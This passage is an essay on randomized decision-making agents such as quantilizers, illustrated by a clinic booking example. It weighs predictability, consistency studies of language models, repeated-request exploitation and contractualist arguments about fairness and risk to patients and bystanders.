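How unpredictable randomness makes an agent depends on what people want to predict. Under the 0.3-quantilizer, nobody can say who will get tomorrow's early slot, not even the patients waiting for an appointment. But a manager planning the clinic's year can predict the agent quite well, because over 3,000 bookings there is a 95 per cent probability that the patient ranked first will get the slot between about 950 and 1,050 times.

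Rare options are part of the pattern too. Suppose the agent gives a 1 per cent probability to a schedule that leaves the clinic short of nurses. Staff are unlikely to see it today. Over 300 independent daily draws, the probability of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.99^300 = 0.951, or about 95 per cent.

It will come up three times a year on average, so the clinic should have a plan for it. To reduce the chance of it happening at all in a year to 5 per cent, the designer would have to cut the daily probability to about one in 5,850.

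Someone who objects that random agents are unpredictable may mean that people can't plan around them, that the agents treat similar cases differently, or that anyone who dislikes an answer can keep asking until it changes.

### Planning around a draw

Ben needs enough notice to arrange a day off work if he gets the slot. He won't have it if the clinic draws lots when he arrives at the desk. But if it draws on Monday for the following Friday and keeps to the result, he can plan as well as if it had picked the patient with the highest score.

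Knowing the odds also helps people plan. A patient with a one-in-three chance of being picked each week has about a 13 per cent chance of missing out five weeks in a row. If treatment has to start within five weeks, that may be too great a risk, and the patient can look for another clinic. Patients can't work out this risk when the clinic uses a secret ranking, even if the ranking always returns the same answer.

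However, some random choices can't be made in advance. A pedestrian stepping into the road needs to know what the approaching car will do now. If self-driving cars stopped at a crossing 99 per cent of the time, publishing that figure would not make it safe to cross there every day for a year. An agent that moves among people should randomize only between actions that people would respond to in the same way, such as stopping one metre or two metres before the line.

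### Noise and published odds

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) makes the best-known case against treating like cases differently. Its examples include two judges in one courthouse who give different sentences for the same crime, and a company whose response to a complaint depends on who handles it. Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book describes a study of judges in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

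Kahneman defined noise as "the variability where you don't want it", according to The Conversation. He objected to it because it causes errors and is unfair. He told UBS that nobody should get a different insurance premium "depending on who the underwriter is". Sunstein told UChicago News that people shouldn't have good or bad luck just because of who decides their case.

Computers seemed to offer a way to remove noise, or unwanted variation, from decisions. In *Governing by Algorithm? No Noise and (Potentially) Less Bias*, Sunstein (2022) made a case for using them in government agencies. A fixed formula gives the same answer every time it gets the same file, but an agent that draws at random brings the variation back.

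A lottery with published odds differs from noise in ways that matter to the people affected. In a noisy office, nobody chose the variation and nobody knows the odds. The odds may also be unequal, since some applicants may know how to reach the lenient clerk. In the clinic's draw, Ana, Ben and Chen each have one chance in three, and the clinic can tell them so beforehand and explain why. The clinic treats them alike until the draw, and differently afterwards only because it has one slot for three people.

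I think this reply works for the clinic but not everywhere. Suppose a court announced that it would toss a coin to decide whether each burglar got five years or nine. The odds would be public and equal, but the sentences would still be unfair, because the court could give everyone seven years. An insurer could likewise charge identical customers the same premium. Publishing the odds removes the secrecy, but the organization still needs a reason for letting like cases end differently. Scarcity is one such reason. Safety can be another, but then the designer has to count the unequal treatment as a drawback of the safety measure.

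### How often do language models change their answers?

Language models often vary in the way that Kahneman and colleagues criticize, because nobody set the odds of each answer. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured this variation by asking models exactly the same question more than once.

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarized 500 US appeals cases on which the judges had disagreed and asked models, with the temperature set to zero, which side should win. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026) entered each of 107 real cases of liver, bile duct and pancreatic cancer on the companies' ordinary websites with default settings, and the models chose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, monitoring and more tests. *Clinical accuracy,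 safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers 150 patient questions about respiratory problems. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and set the temperature to 0.4.

| Decision | Identical runs | What counts as a change | How often it happened |
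|---|---|---|---|
| Who should win a legal case | 20 | Any answer differs from the others | Claude 3.5: 10.6%; GPT-4o: 43.0%; Gemini 1.5: 50.4% |
| Which cancer treatment to start | 4 | A later answer differs from the first | Gemini 3 Pro: 12.8%; GPT-5.2: 22.7%; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 28.0%; GPT-4o: 30.2% |
| What to tell a patient | 2 | The advice differs in a medically important way | ChatGPT-5.5: 6.0%; Gemini 3.5 Flash: 10.7%; Grok 4.1: 15.3% |
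| Who is to blame in a dispute | 3 | The answers disagree | 4% to 13%, depending on the model |

The rows are not directly comparable, because more runs give a model more opportunities to change its answer. If a model gives its less likely answer to a case 5 per cent of the time, there is a 64 per cent chance that it will do so at least once in 20 runs, but only about a 10 per cent chance that two runs will disagree. The legal figures therefore overstate the inconsistency that a client who asked twice would see. Even so, a one-in-four chance of getting a different cancer treatment recommendation on a second query is hard to defend.

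Other studies found that models change their answers at rates from very low to very high. In one of the more reassuring, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer to 98.8 per cent of moral questions two weeks later, and a Claude Haiku model to 97.5 per cent after four weeks. For Luna, at a temperature of 1, the figure was 85.6 per cent. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested 19 model configurations ten times each on moral questions about healthcare, and the typical configuration gave its most common rating between 63 and 84 per cent of the time, depending on the question. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* used four deliberately difficult hospital decisions, and some models changed their recommendation up to 40 per cent of the time.

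A more consistent model isn't necessarily a better one. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* describes ten runs on each of 45 cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on only 11 per cent of the cases, but it was always wrong on 49 per cent. The newer o4-mini-high was inconsistent in this way on 44 per cent and always wrong on only 9 per cent. On average, a patient would still get better advice from o4-mini-high.

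Consistency also does little for someone the agent always helps last. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) asked four models whom a robot should help first, running each prompt 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. On 302 of the 576 prompts, the model made the same choice every time. In one scenario, a celebrity and an ordinary traveller both needed to rebook a ticket. GPT-4o put the celebrity first in all 100 runs on 14 of the 16 versions of that prompt.

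Variation tends to be greatest in hard cases. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert review pairs of answers in which a model had reached opposite conclusions. The expert found no unsound reasoning in any of them, only differences in the weight given to each argument. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found the most instability in morally ambiguous disputes. The models might therefore seem to choose at random exactly when a lottery would be fair, because the options are nearly equal.

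The odds of this accidental lottery depend on things that shouldn't matter. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold a dispute from a different point of view without changing the conflict, the verdict changed 24.3 per cent of the time. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had models rewrite 1,000 complaints about banks and lenders in 36 styles that varied with the writer's supposed age, education, region and social status. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about compensation 3.8 per cent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 6.3 per cent with GPT-5-mini. The rewriting sometimes altered a fact, but decisions still differed among versions that passed a check for such changes.

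Priest also found that the styles of older, better-educated and higher-status people got slightly more generous treatment, though compensation rates never differed by more than half a percentage point between groups. An audit that compared only group averages would find almost nothing wrong, because individual gains and losses from odd word choices would cancel out.

### Asking again until the answer changes

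Patients and customers can be as tempted to repeat a draw as the people who run it. If the clinic's agent draws again each time Ben submits a new request, five requests raise his chance of winning at least once from 33 to 87 per cent. The slot then goes to the patient who has the most time and persistence, or who knows that asking again works.

Repeated requests are also a safety problem. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022), a paper on programs that classify cases at random, notes that a program with 99 per cent accuracy on each case will probably fail within a few hundred attacks. The calculation is the same as for the clinic's 1 per cent schedule, except that the attacker decides the number of draws. If a quantilizer takes a disastrous action once in 10,000 choices, someone who can make it choose 1,000 times has almost a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

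Repeating a request exactly won't change a deterministic agent's decision, but rewording it might. In Priest's study, at least one of the 36 styles changed the compensation decision for 14.6 per cent of complaints with GPT-4o-mini and 22.9 per cent with GPT-5-mini. A customer with one of those complaints could keep rewriting the letter until it worked.

### When unpredictability is the purpose

Sometimes an agent has to be unpredictable to do its job. A guard who can check only one of four gates each night, like a rock-paper-scissors player, can be exploited if the choice is predictable. If the guard chooses at random with equal odds, even a thief who knows the rule has a one-in-four risk of picking the guarded gate.

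An agent that chooses at random only has to keep its next choice secret. Suppose a restaurant saves $50 a day by not cleaning its kitchen, and inspectors visit on one day in 20, chosen at random. Skipping the cleaning then loses money on average if the fine is above $1,000. The fine only deters the owner if they know roughly how likely a visit is, so the inspectors should publish the odds and hide the dates. The inspectors also need a real random number generator. If a language model chose which of four servers to inspect and hardly ever picked one of them, as the Gemini models did in an earlier experiment, an attacker could hide on that server.

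The owner can accept this rule more easily than Ben can accept losing a draw for treatment. An owner who cleans every day has nothing to fear from a visit on any date and can still plan. The inspections also protect honest owners from competitors who cut corners. If the selection is random, a visit doesn't mean that anyone suspects the owner.

*Randomization and the Fourth Amendment* (Harcourt and Meares, 2011) applies similar reasoning to police searches in the United States. They propose random stops, like those at a checkpoint, in place of stops based on an officer's suspicion of a particular person. This would spread the burden more evenly and leave less room for discrimination. *Randomizing Immigration Enforcement* (Benin, 2013) examines how the proposal might work for immigration checks.

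Randomness makes the choice of whom to search fairer, but it doesn't show that the search is justified. Harcourt and Meares note that the legal debate over random drug tests and checkpoints is about whether evenhandedness is worth the loss of privacy. When Washington's transit police announced "random, unannounced" bag inspections, the Independent Institute, a think tank, called them a violation of rights that would probably achieve nothing. It pointed out that the system had 86 rail stations and more than 12,000 bus stops. If ten teams of inspectors were spread evenly, the chance of finding one at a given stop would be below one in a thousand, which would hardly deter a bomber. And if the teams stand only at stations in poor neighbourhoods, picking passengers at random doesn't make the searches evenhanded across the city.

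### Making a random agent steadier

Unintended variation needs different treatment from a deliberate draw. Setting the temperature to zero reduces unintended variation, but not always enough. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested models that judge other models' answers. At a temperature of zero, a Claude Haiku model changed 0.13 per cent of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5 to 10 per cent.

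Another option is to run the model several times and take a vote. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needed, on average, 11 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs. Voting helps least in close cases. If a model picks Ana over Ben 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 runs picks her only 75 per cent of the time. Voting also doesn't fully remove the effects of wording. When Priest took a majority vote over three standardized versions of each complaint, GPT-4o-mini's rate of conflicting decisions fell only from 4.1 to 3.6 per cent.

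Once the scores are reasonably stable, the clinic can also make its deliberate draw more predictable. The table shows how four possible rules affect a single slot. The last column gives the most that any schedule's probability can rise above its share of the receptionist's bookings, and this maximum limits hidden harm.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chen | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw once and keep the result | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.3 times |
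| Give each patient a permanent random number | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.3 times |
| Raise the acceptable score from 8 to 9 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 5 times |
| Draw only if scores are within half a point | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 times |

**Drawing once** has the smallest downside. The clinic stores the result for each slot and gives the same answer to anyone who asks again. It has to attach the result to the slot and the patient instead of the text of the request, or a reworded message will start a new draw. The result also shouldn't last too long. Suppose one of three daily timetables has a hidden flaw. If the clinic draws every day, it uses the flawed timetable on about 100 days out of 300. If it draws once for the whole year, it has a one-in-three chance of using that timetable on all 300. The expected harm is the same, so the safety limit still holds, but the whole year depends on one draw. Keeping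 one winner all year would also leave the losing patients without another chance.

The software can compute a permanent number for each patient from their record and a secret key, and give the slot to the patient with the lowest number. It then doesn't need to store results, and asking again doesn't help unless someone can register under a second name. But this is unfair over time, because if the same three patients compete for ten weeks, the same one wins every week. With a new draw each week, each patient would have less than a 2 per cent chance of losing all ten. Including the date in the calculation solves this by giving everyone a new number for each slot.

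Fixing the draw can also give nearly identical people different results. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) discusses a 2019 method by Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan for turning a random classifier into a fixed one. They observed that it typically gives similar people very different results. The 2022 paper looks for a way to fix the results while treating similar people similarly. Such a method would suit refund decisions, where two similar customers can both be paid, but it can't help when Ana and Ben are similar and there is only one slot.

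Narrowing the acceptable set makes the winner easier to guess, though it eliminates Chen's chance. If his claim is as strong as the others', the draw is no longer fair to him. Narrowing also weakens the protection against errors in the score, because each remaining schedule is more likely to be chosen. But if the clinic removes an option for a reason that doesn't depend on the score, such as a missing blood test, the draw becomes both safer and more predictable.

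Randomizing only near ties suits a clinic that draws lots for fairness, because fairness most clearly requires a lottery when patients' claims are equal or nearly equal. Like a partial lottery, though, this method has a sharp cut-off. With a margin of half a point, a patient 0.4 points behind gets an even chance and a patient 0.6 points behind gets none.

Choosing at random only when options are nearly tied is a poor rule for safety. A serious error in the score is likely to put the faulty schedule well ahead of the rest. The agent would then find no near tie and book that schedule every time, just as a maximizer would. A designer who worries about large errors needs the agent to keep choosing at random even when one option seems clearly best.

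## Can a random policy be justified to each person it affects?

Suppose the clinic's agent gives the early slot to Chen on a day when Ana's schedule scored highest. Ana may not care that the policy works well on average, since the benefits could all have gone to other people. A utilitarian would tell her that those benefits add up to more than her loss, but the philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks we owe her a better answer.

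Under Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. An objection to a principle must concern its effect on one individual, so people can't add their complaints together. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) retells Scanlon's example of Jones, who is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes. However many millions are watching, no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his, so the station should rescue him.

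According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the test is based on what people in a given position generally have reason to want, not on one person's unusual tastes. It also allows people to object to how a principle treats them, even if it doesn't make them worse off.

Risk is a problem for this theory. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a careful driver accidentally kills Bob, who has benefited from cars all his life. Before the accident, Bob had good reason to accept a rule that allows driving, because the benefits to him outweighed a tiny risk of death. But his death gives him a far stronger complaint against the rule than anyone would have about having to walk. The rule passes if we judge it ex ante, by people's chances beforehand, but if we judge it ex post, by what happened to them, it seems to fail, as does nearly everything else that a large population does. Scanlon favoured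 the ex post view in his 1998 book but has since moved away from it.

In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015), the legal scholar Barbara Fried concludes that many contractualist principles amount to adding up harms and benefits under another name. She argues that the others would forbid all action if they covered ordinary conduct that puts people at risk.

### Judging by people's chances

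Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). His main example is a virus that will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines. Rüger (2018) discusses this example in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*.

| Vaccine | What it does | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child but paralyses one leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
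| 2 | Gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |
| 3 | Saves everyone except 1,000 children whose identities we know | Certain death | Death |

Judged ex post, Vaccine 1 is best, because children will die if we choose either of the others. Frick argues for Vaccine 2. Suppose that only one child, Ann, had the virus, and that life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 to her on a scale from 0 for death to 10 for full health. Vaccine 1 would then be worth 8, and Vaccine 2 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2, and the same reasoning applies to each of the other children. We could therefore truthfully tell every child, including those who die, that "we did what was in your own best interest".

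Frick also objects that the ex post view can't distinguish between Vaccines 2 and 3. About 1,000 children die either way, but it seems worse to choose a vaccine when we know exactly which children it will fail.

In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, James (2012) also recommends the ex ante view, and adds that the relevant risk depends on who is deciding. The risk of killing someone on one trip to the shop may be too small for a careful driver to consider, but the people who write traffic rules should consider it because they can foresee thousands of trips. Similarly, the designer of a booking agent has to consider risks that would be negligible in any single booking. According to James, an injured person can still be the one who was wronged. Their complaint would be that whoever imposed the risk could have known that somebody in their situation would probably get hurt.

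### Judging by results

In 1998, Sophia Reibetanz objected to the ex ante view with the case of a field that contains an unexploded mine. A hundred people work there, and only one other person, Z, can disarm the mine. Z will certainly catch pneumonia by disarming it. If Z does nothing, the mine will injure exactly one worker, and the injury is ten times as bad as pneumonia.

If pneumonia counts as a loss of 1, Z has a complaint of 1 against having to help. Each worker has a 1 per cent chance of losing 10, so each has a complaint of only 0.1. Z could then refuse to help, although everyone knows that somebody will be badly hurt. On the ex post view, the injured worker's complaint is 10, so Z has to help.

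James replies that this is an easy rescue. Each worker faces a substantial danger and Z faces only a mild illness, so we shouldn't discount the workers' claims to help by the exact probability that each of them is the victim. This gives the right answer about the mine. But Frick's argument for Vaccine 2 relies on discounting complaints in this way, so an ex ante contractualist has to explain when to discount them.

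Rüger's objection uses a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes. One box is made of ordinary glass and the other 25 of extra-heavy glass. The villain will either shoot the hostage behind the ordinary glass, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, whom the broken glass will disfigure, leaving them at 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see that Zeta is behind the ordinary glass, both kinds of contractualist will save her. But suppose that the boxes are opaque, and nobody knows who is where. The expected value for each hostage is then

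- (25/26) × 10 = 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box;
- (1/26) × 10 + (25/26) × 9.5 = 9.52 if the villain shoots at the other 25.

On Frick's view, once the boxes are opaque, we should let one person die to spare 25 others a much smaller injury. Rüger can't see why the opacity should matter. Frick could accept the result, since he describes his approach as counting the numbers without aggregating. Rüger answers that the number of hostages doesn't affect how badly any one of them would suffer, which is why contractualists refused to add up complaints.

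Rüger prefers an ex post view that considers how likely each bad result is, and cites Joe Horton for a similar account. Horton's later paper, *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020), examines the common belief that saving enough people from paralysis can matter more than saving one life, but saving people from migraines never can. *Aggregation and Reductio* (Wu, 2021) summarizes Horton's objection that such views give unacceptable answers when there are risks and several decisions.

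Ex ante views could face a conflict between judgements about single choices and judgements about a series of them. Suppose a hospital accepts a one-in-a-million risk of a death to spare a million people a migraine. Taken once, this decision seems reasonable. After a million such decisions, the hospital should expect to have caused one death to prevent migraines, although it approved of every decision. Wu replies that the same conflict arises without any risk, and rejects the assumptions that connect the two kinds of judgement. The problem is relevant to software agents because they make so many small decisions.

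The ex post view also has a problem with numbers, since its verdict can depend on how many people a decision covers. In one of Steuwer's cases, polluted water will cause each of California's 40 million residents to lose a little finger. A chemical would prevent this but has an independent one-in-40-million chance of killing each person. There is a 63 per cent chance that it kills somebody in the state, but only about a 1 per cent chance that it kills somebody in Santa Barbara County, which has 450,000 residents. If we weight the worst complaint by its probability, it could therefore be wrong for the state to use the chemical but permissible for every county to do so, although each resident faces the same risk either way. By the same reasoning, it might be wrong for a company to install an agent in 1,000 clinics even though each clinic could permissibly install it separately.

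### What can Ana, Ben and Chen complain about?

The table compares the patients' chances of getting the early slot. The softmax policy in it chooses only among the three acceptable schedules.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Chen | Who can object to their chances? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the top score | 100% | 0% | 0% | Ben and Chen, if they need the slot as much as Ana |
| 0.3-quantilizer | 33% | 33% | 33% | Ana, if she needs it more |
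| Softmax, T = 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | Chen, and to a lesser extent Ben, if their needs equal Ana's |

Suppose all three need the slot equally. If we consider every rule the clinic could adopt, the equal draw is the hardest to reject, since any other rule gives somebody less than a one-in-three chance. A simple ex ante comparison between the quantilizer and always booking Ana seems to favour always booking Ana, because the quantilizer lowers her chance by 67 percentage points and raises Ben's and Chen's by only 33 each. But this result depends on the assumption that Ana was entitled to a certain win. The clinic could just as well always book Ben, and he would then lose 67 points from a switch to the quantilizer.

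The ex post view does little to support the draw. Under any policy, one patient gets the slot and two don't, and the losers are equally badly off. If Ana needs the slot more, the strongest complaint arises when she loses, so the clinic should always book her.

An ex post contractualist could still defend the draw by appealing to how the clinic treats people. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that if a rescuer who can save either five people or one tosses a coin, any of the five could object that the rescuer is acting as if they weren't there, since a coin toss would be right if the choice were between one person and another. Ben could make the same objection to a rule that always books Ana, because the clinic would do the same thing if he weren't on the list.

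It may also matter whether Ben really could have won. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that equal chances don't justify a result to the loser unless the result could also easily have gone the other way. This excludes many lotteries that are random only because nobody knows what will happen. If the clinic's program always starts from the same seed, Ben's loss may have been settled as soon as the staff closed the list. Steuwer would then call him doomed instead of luckless, and thinks doomed people have a stronger complaint. Frick doesn't think this difference matters, because he judges chances by what people know. A clinic can avoid the dispute by using a number from a physical lottery held after it closes the list.

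### What about a bystander?

Dana is a patient at the clinic who doesn't want the early slot. She needs a blood test later that day, and the agent may have overrated a schedule that leaves too few nurses to do it. If the clinic uses such a schedule, she will be harmed. Like Bob, she faces a risk from a practice that benefits other people, but the booking brings her no benefit.

Dana's risk is the chance that the agent picks a schedule times the chance that the schedule contains the error, summed over all the schedules. If Ana's top-scoring schedule has a 6 per cent chance of error and the others have none, always picking the top-scoring schedule gives Dana a 6 per cent risk. The quantilizer picks that schedule one time in three, so it lowers her risk to 2 per cent. The other rows show her risk when other schedules may contain the error.

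| Schedules with a 6% chance of the error | Always take the top score | 0.3-quantilizer | Softmax, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's only | 6% | 2% | 4% |
| Ben's only | 0% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Chen's only | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |
| All three | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The draw helps Dana only if an error is more likely in Ana's schedule than in Ben's and Chen's on average. The safety justification therefore depends on errors being more common at the top of the ranking. They often are, because overrated schedules move up the list. But if a mistake in the staff rota causes the nursing shortage, that mistake affects every schedule, and random choice gives no protection.

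Dana could also rightly object that if the clinic knows the danger is in Ana's schedule, it should repair or skip that schedule, which would reduce her risk to zero. The draw is easier to defend when the staff suspect that one of the three schedules is faulty but can't tell which, because Dana's risk is then 2 per cent whichever schedule has the fault.

On Steuwer's view, a draw with real chances also gives Dana a chance to escape a harm that may otherwise be certain. If Ana's schedule already contains the error, a clinic that always takes the top score is certain to harm Dana, though nobody knows it yet. If the clinic uses the quantilizer instead, she has a two-in-three chance of escaping.

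An ex post contractualist may find this less persuasive. If the clinic makes 300 bookings a year, each with somebody in Dana's position, a 6 per cent risk leads to about 18 injuries and a 2 per cent risk to about six. Somebody is almost certain to be hurt under either policy, and the worst complaint is equally strong under both. Scanlon allows numbers to break a tie between equally strong complaints, so this view can still favour the quantilizer, but because it harms fewer people rather than because it lowers the risk to each.

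### "You had a better option"

When Chen wins, Ana can point to the agent's log and complain that the clinic rated her schedule higher but didn't choose it. The strength of her complaint depends on why her schedule scored two points more. If the points were for saving staff time, her complaint is weak under Scanlon's test, because only personal reasons count and the wasted time is no special loss to her. If the points were for severe pain, she has lost something her need gave her reason to expect.

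The clinic's best reply is that the rule lowered everyone's risk, including hers. This is plausible if patients change places from one booking to the next. Suppose that Ana is equally likely to be ranked first, second or third, or to be the bystander, and that the danger lies only in the top schedule. If the clinic always takes the top score, her overall chances per booking are

- 1/4 × 100% = 25% of getting the slot, and 1/4 × 6% = 1.5% of coming to harm.

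With the quantilizer they are

- 3/4 × 33.3% = 25% of getting the slot, and 1/4 × 2% = 0.5% of coming to harm.

She has the same chance of an appointment and a third of the risk. In exchange, the patient ranked first gets the slot less often, which matters if the ranking reflects need. Someone who didn't know where she would be ranked could reasonably accept this. This reasoning resembles Frick's argument about Ann, because the rule serves each patient's interests when nobody knows who will lose.

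On the day of the booking, though, the clinic knows that Ana is ranked first. Steuwer gives an example that counts against ignoring this. A doctor has to give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, who have different diseases. The doctor doesn't know who has which disease, so each patient seems to have the same prospects. But the treatment will help one and harm the other, and the doctor should admit that their interests conflict. Likewise, the clinic can't say that today's draw was in Ana's interest. It can say only that she had reason to accept the rule in advance.

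If Ana didn't have that reason, we have to weigh her loss directly against Dana's safety. The draw lowers Ana's chance of the slot by about 67 percentage points and Dana's risk of harm by 4. If the strength of a complaint is proportional to chance times loss, Dana's complaint is stronger only if the harm to her would be more than about 17 times as bad as missing the slot would be for Ana. That could easily be true if Dana might die, but probably not if she would only have to come back the next day.

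On Frick's view, more bystanders wouldn't strengthen Dana's complaint. Rüger describes Frick's example of Jones, a trapped miner who will certainly die without an expensive rescue. The money could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 per cent for each of 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, since nobody else's complaint is as strong as his. But if there were 1,000 other miners, Frick thinks his theory would go too far, and that we should also consider the much greater loss of life. Rüger thinks this fallback makes the theory ad hoc. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) argues, against the most popular ex ante and ex post views, that we should sometimes protect many people from a small risk of serious harm instead of saving a few from the same harm for certain. If that is right, a hundred people in Dana's position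 could outweigh Ana even if one could not.

### Unequal risks

The clinic can't truthfully say that it lowered everyone's risk if the draw moves risk from one person to another. Suppose that Dana depends on Ana's schedule being sound, and two other patients, Eli and Fay, depend on Ben's and Chen's. Each schedule has a 6 per cent chance of error. Always choosing the top-scoring schedule, Ana's, puts the whole 6 per cent on Dana. With the quantilizer, each of the three patients faces 2 per cent, a risk that Eli and Fay would not otherwise face.

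An ex ante contractualist can defend the draw, because it reduces the largest risk that anyone faces from 6 per cent to 2 per cent. An ex post contractualist sees no improvement, because somebody gets hurt in about six bookings out of 100 under either policy, and the injury is just as bad.

Eli might also object that he never benefits from early appointments. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a similar complaint from Jeb, an Amish farmer who avoids modern technology and dies when debris from a passing aircraft falls on him. One reply is that Jeb benefits from a broader rule that leaves people free to live as they choose, even if this puts others at slight risk. Eli benefits similarly from the booking system if he may need an early slot one day. If he can never use one, for example because his care home's transport doesn't run before noon, the clinic should either make early slots accessible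 to him or avoid exposing him to the risk. It could offer to compensate him if he gets hurt, although *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that it is difficult to explain on the ex ante view why it should.

### Past neglect

A quantilizer's odds come from past behaviour, so the clinic's reply is also weak for patients it used to neglect. Suppose Chen needs an interpreter, and the receptionist avoided the extra work by choosing his schedule only 2 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent each for Ana's and Ben's. The 0.3-quantilizer would then give Ana and Ben a 47 per cent chance each and Chen about 7 per cent. If she had never chosen his schedule, he would have no chance. Even on a day when he wins, Chen can object that his need for an interpreter should never have lowered his odds.

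The safety guarantee has the same weakness. It applies to each person separately, as a contractualist would want. The expected harm to any one person is at most 1/q times what it was when the receptionist made the bookings. But this limit is higher for people who were already at greater risk. If her bookings harmed patients without a telephone 5 per cent of the time and other patients 0.1 per cent of the time, the limits for the 0.3-quantilizer are about 17 and 0.3 per cent. The clinic can't justify the 17 per cent limit by comparing the agent with the receptionist, because patients without a telephone could reasonably have rejected her practice too.

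### A grave decision made once

Suppose that three patients will die without the last intensive care bed. With it, Ana has a 90 per cent chance of survival, Ben 80 and Chen 70. Compared with giving Ana the bed, an equal draw raises her risk of death from 10 to 70 per cent, while lowering Ben's from 100 to about 73 and Chen's from 100 to about 77. The hospital could not tell Ana that the draw reduced her risk, and she may never benefit from the rule later, so it would have to justify the draw as fair to Ben and Chen.

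Frick's argument begins with a single child, so it doesn't depend on many repetitions. It does require an option that is in the interest of everyone affected, and there is no such option here.

People may object to a lottery over lives even when it improves everyone's chances. Steuwer retells a story from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for it, about an Allied air base in the Second World War where pilots had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half the pilots would have carried more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the rest would not have needed to fly. Choosing that half by lot would have doubled each pilot's chance of survival, but the base rejected the plan. Steuwer attributes the refusal to the horror of sending particular people to certain death. He borrows a test from Frick that requires each step of a plan to be justifiable to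 everyone, not just the plan as a whole. Sending out the chosen pilots fails this test even if the lottery was fair.

The intensive care bed is different because any choice condemns two of the patients. A lottery between patients with equal prospects could therefore pass the test at every step. But a 20-point difference in survival gives Ana a strong case for the bed.

High stakes also make it harder to excuse a lack of information. Frick accepts that we can expect people to do only so much to find out who is at risk. But if a faulty schedule could kill Dana, reducing her risk from 6 to 2 per cent isn't enough when a nurse could check the schedule in ten minutes.

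### If the draw can still be reversed

In an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Frances Kamm compares two rules for ambulances. One allows drivers to speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. The other forbids a driver to brake for a pedestrian in the road if the delay would kill five patients. Many people accept the rule about speeding but reject the rule about braking, although the numbers are the same. A pedestrian might agree to a small risk in advance, but it is much harder to ask her to die when the driver can still stop.

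Suppose the clinic draws Chen's schedule for Friday on Monday, and on Wednesday a nurse discovers that it will leave Dana without her blood test. The clinic can no longer say that Dana's risk is only 2 per cent. Her complaint is now about a harm that is certain to happen, so both kinds of contractualist would tell the clinic to repair or replace the schedule.

Ana's complaint on Wednesday is no stronger than it was before the draw. Everyone knew that two of the three patients would lose, and the clinic has only learned which two. Rüger imagines a choice between two vaccines, each of which will fail a different group of 1,000 children, and we don't know who they are. If we choose one vaccine and then learn the names of the children it will fail, switching to the other would favour one group over another. For the same reason, and because of the redraw problem, the clinic shouldn't cancel Chen's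 appointment just because Ana now knows she lost.

If a clinic holds a random draw on Monday and acts on the result on Friday, it has four days to find a mistake that would hurt Dana. When the agent draws and acts within the same second, her only protection is the chance that the draw won't harm her.

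## Do people accept being subject to random choice?

Ana may have good reason to accept a lottery and still resent it when the clinic holds one. Psychologists and economists have studied what people think of random choice. Most studies ask people to judge a lottery or to decide for others, rather than asking how they felt after losing one, and only a few involve machines.

### Lotteries and expert committees

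The largest experiment on lotteries took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025), 15,380 people in 14 countries considered a clinic that had 1,000 nurses and 500 doses of vaccine. About half of them read that the clinic would put all the nurses' names in a container and draw 500. The others read that independent doctors would study the nurses' medical histories and choose the 500 who would benefit most. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the method they had read about was appropriate.

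The lottery scored 37 on average and the committee 61. The committee scored higher in every country, but support for the lottery varied widely.

| Country | Lottery | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| India | 62 | 70 |
| China | 61 | 69 |
| United States | 50 | 64 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 66 |
| France | 22 | 54 |
| Chile | 21 | 51 |

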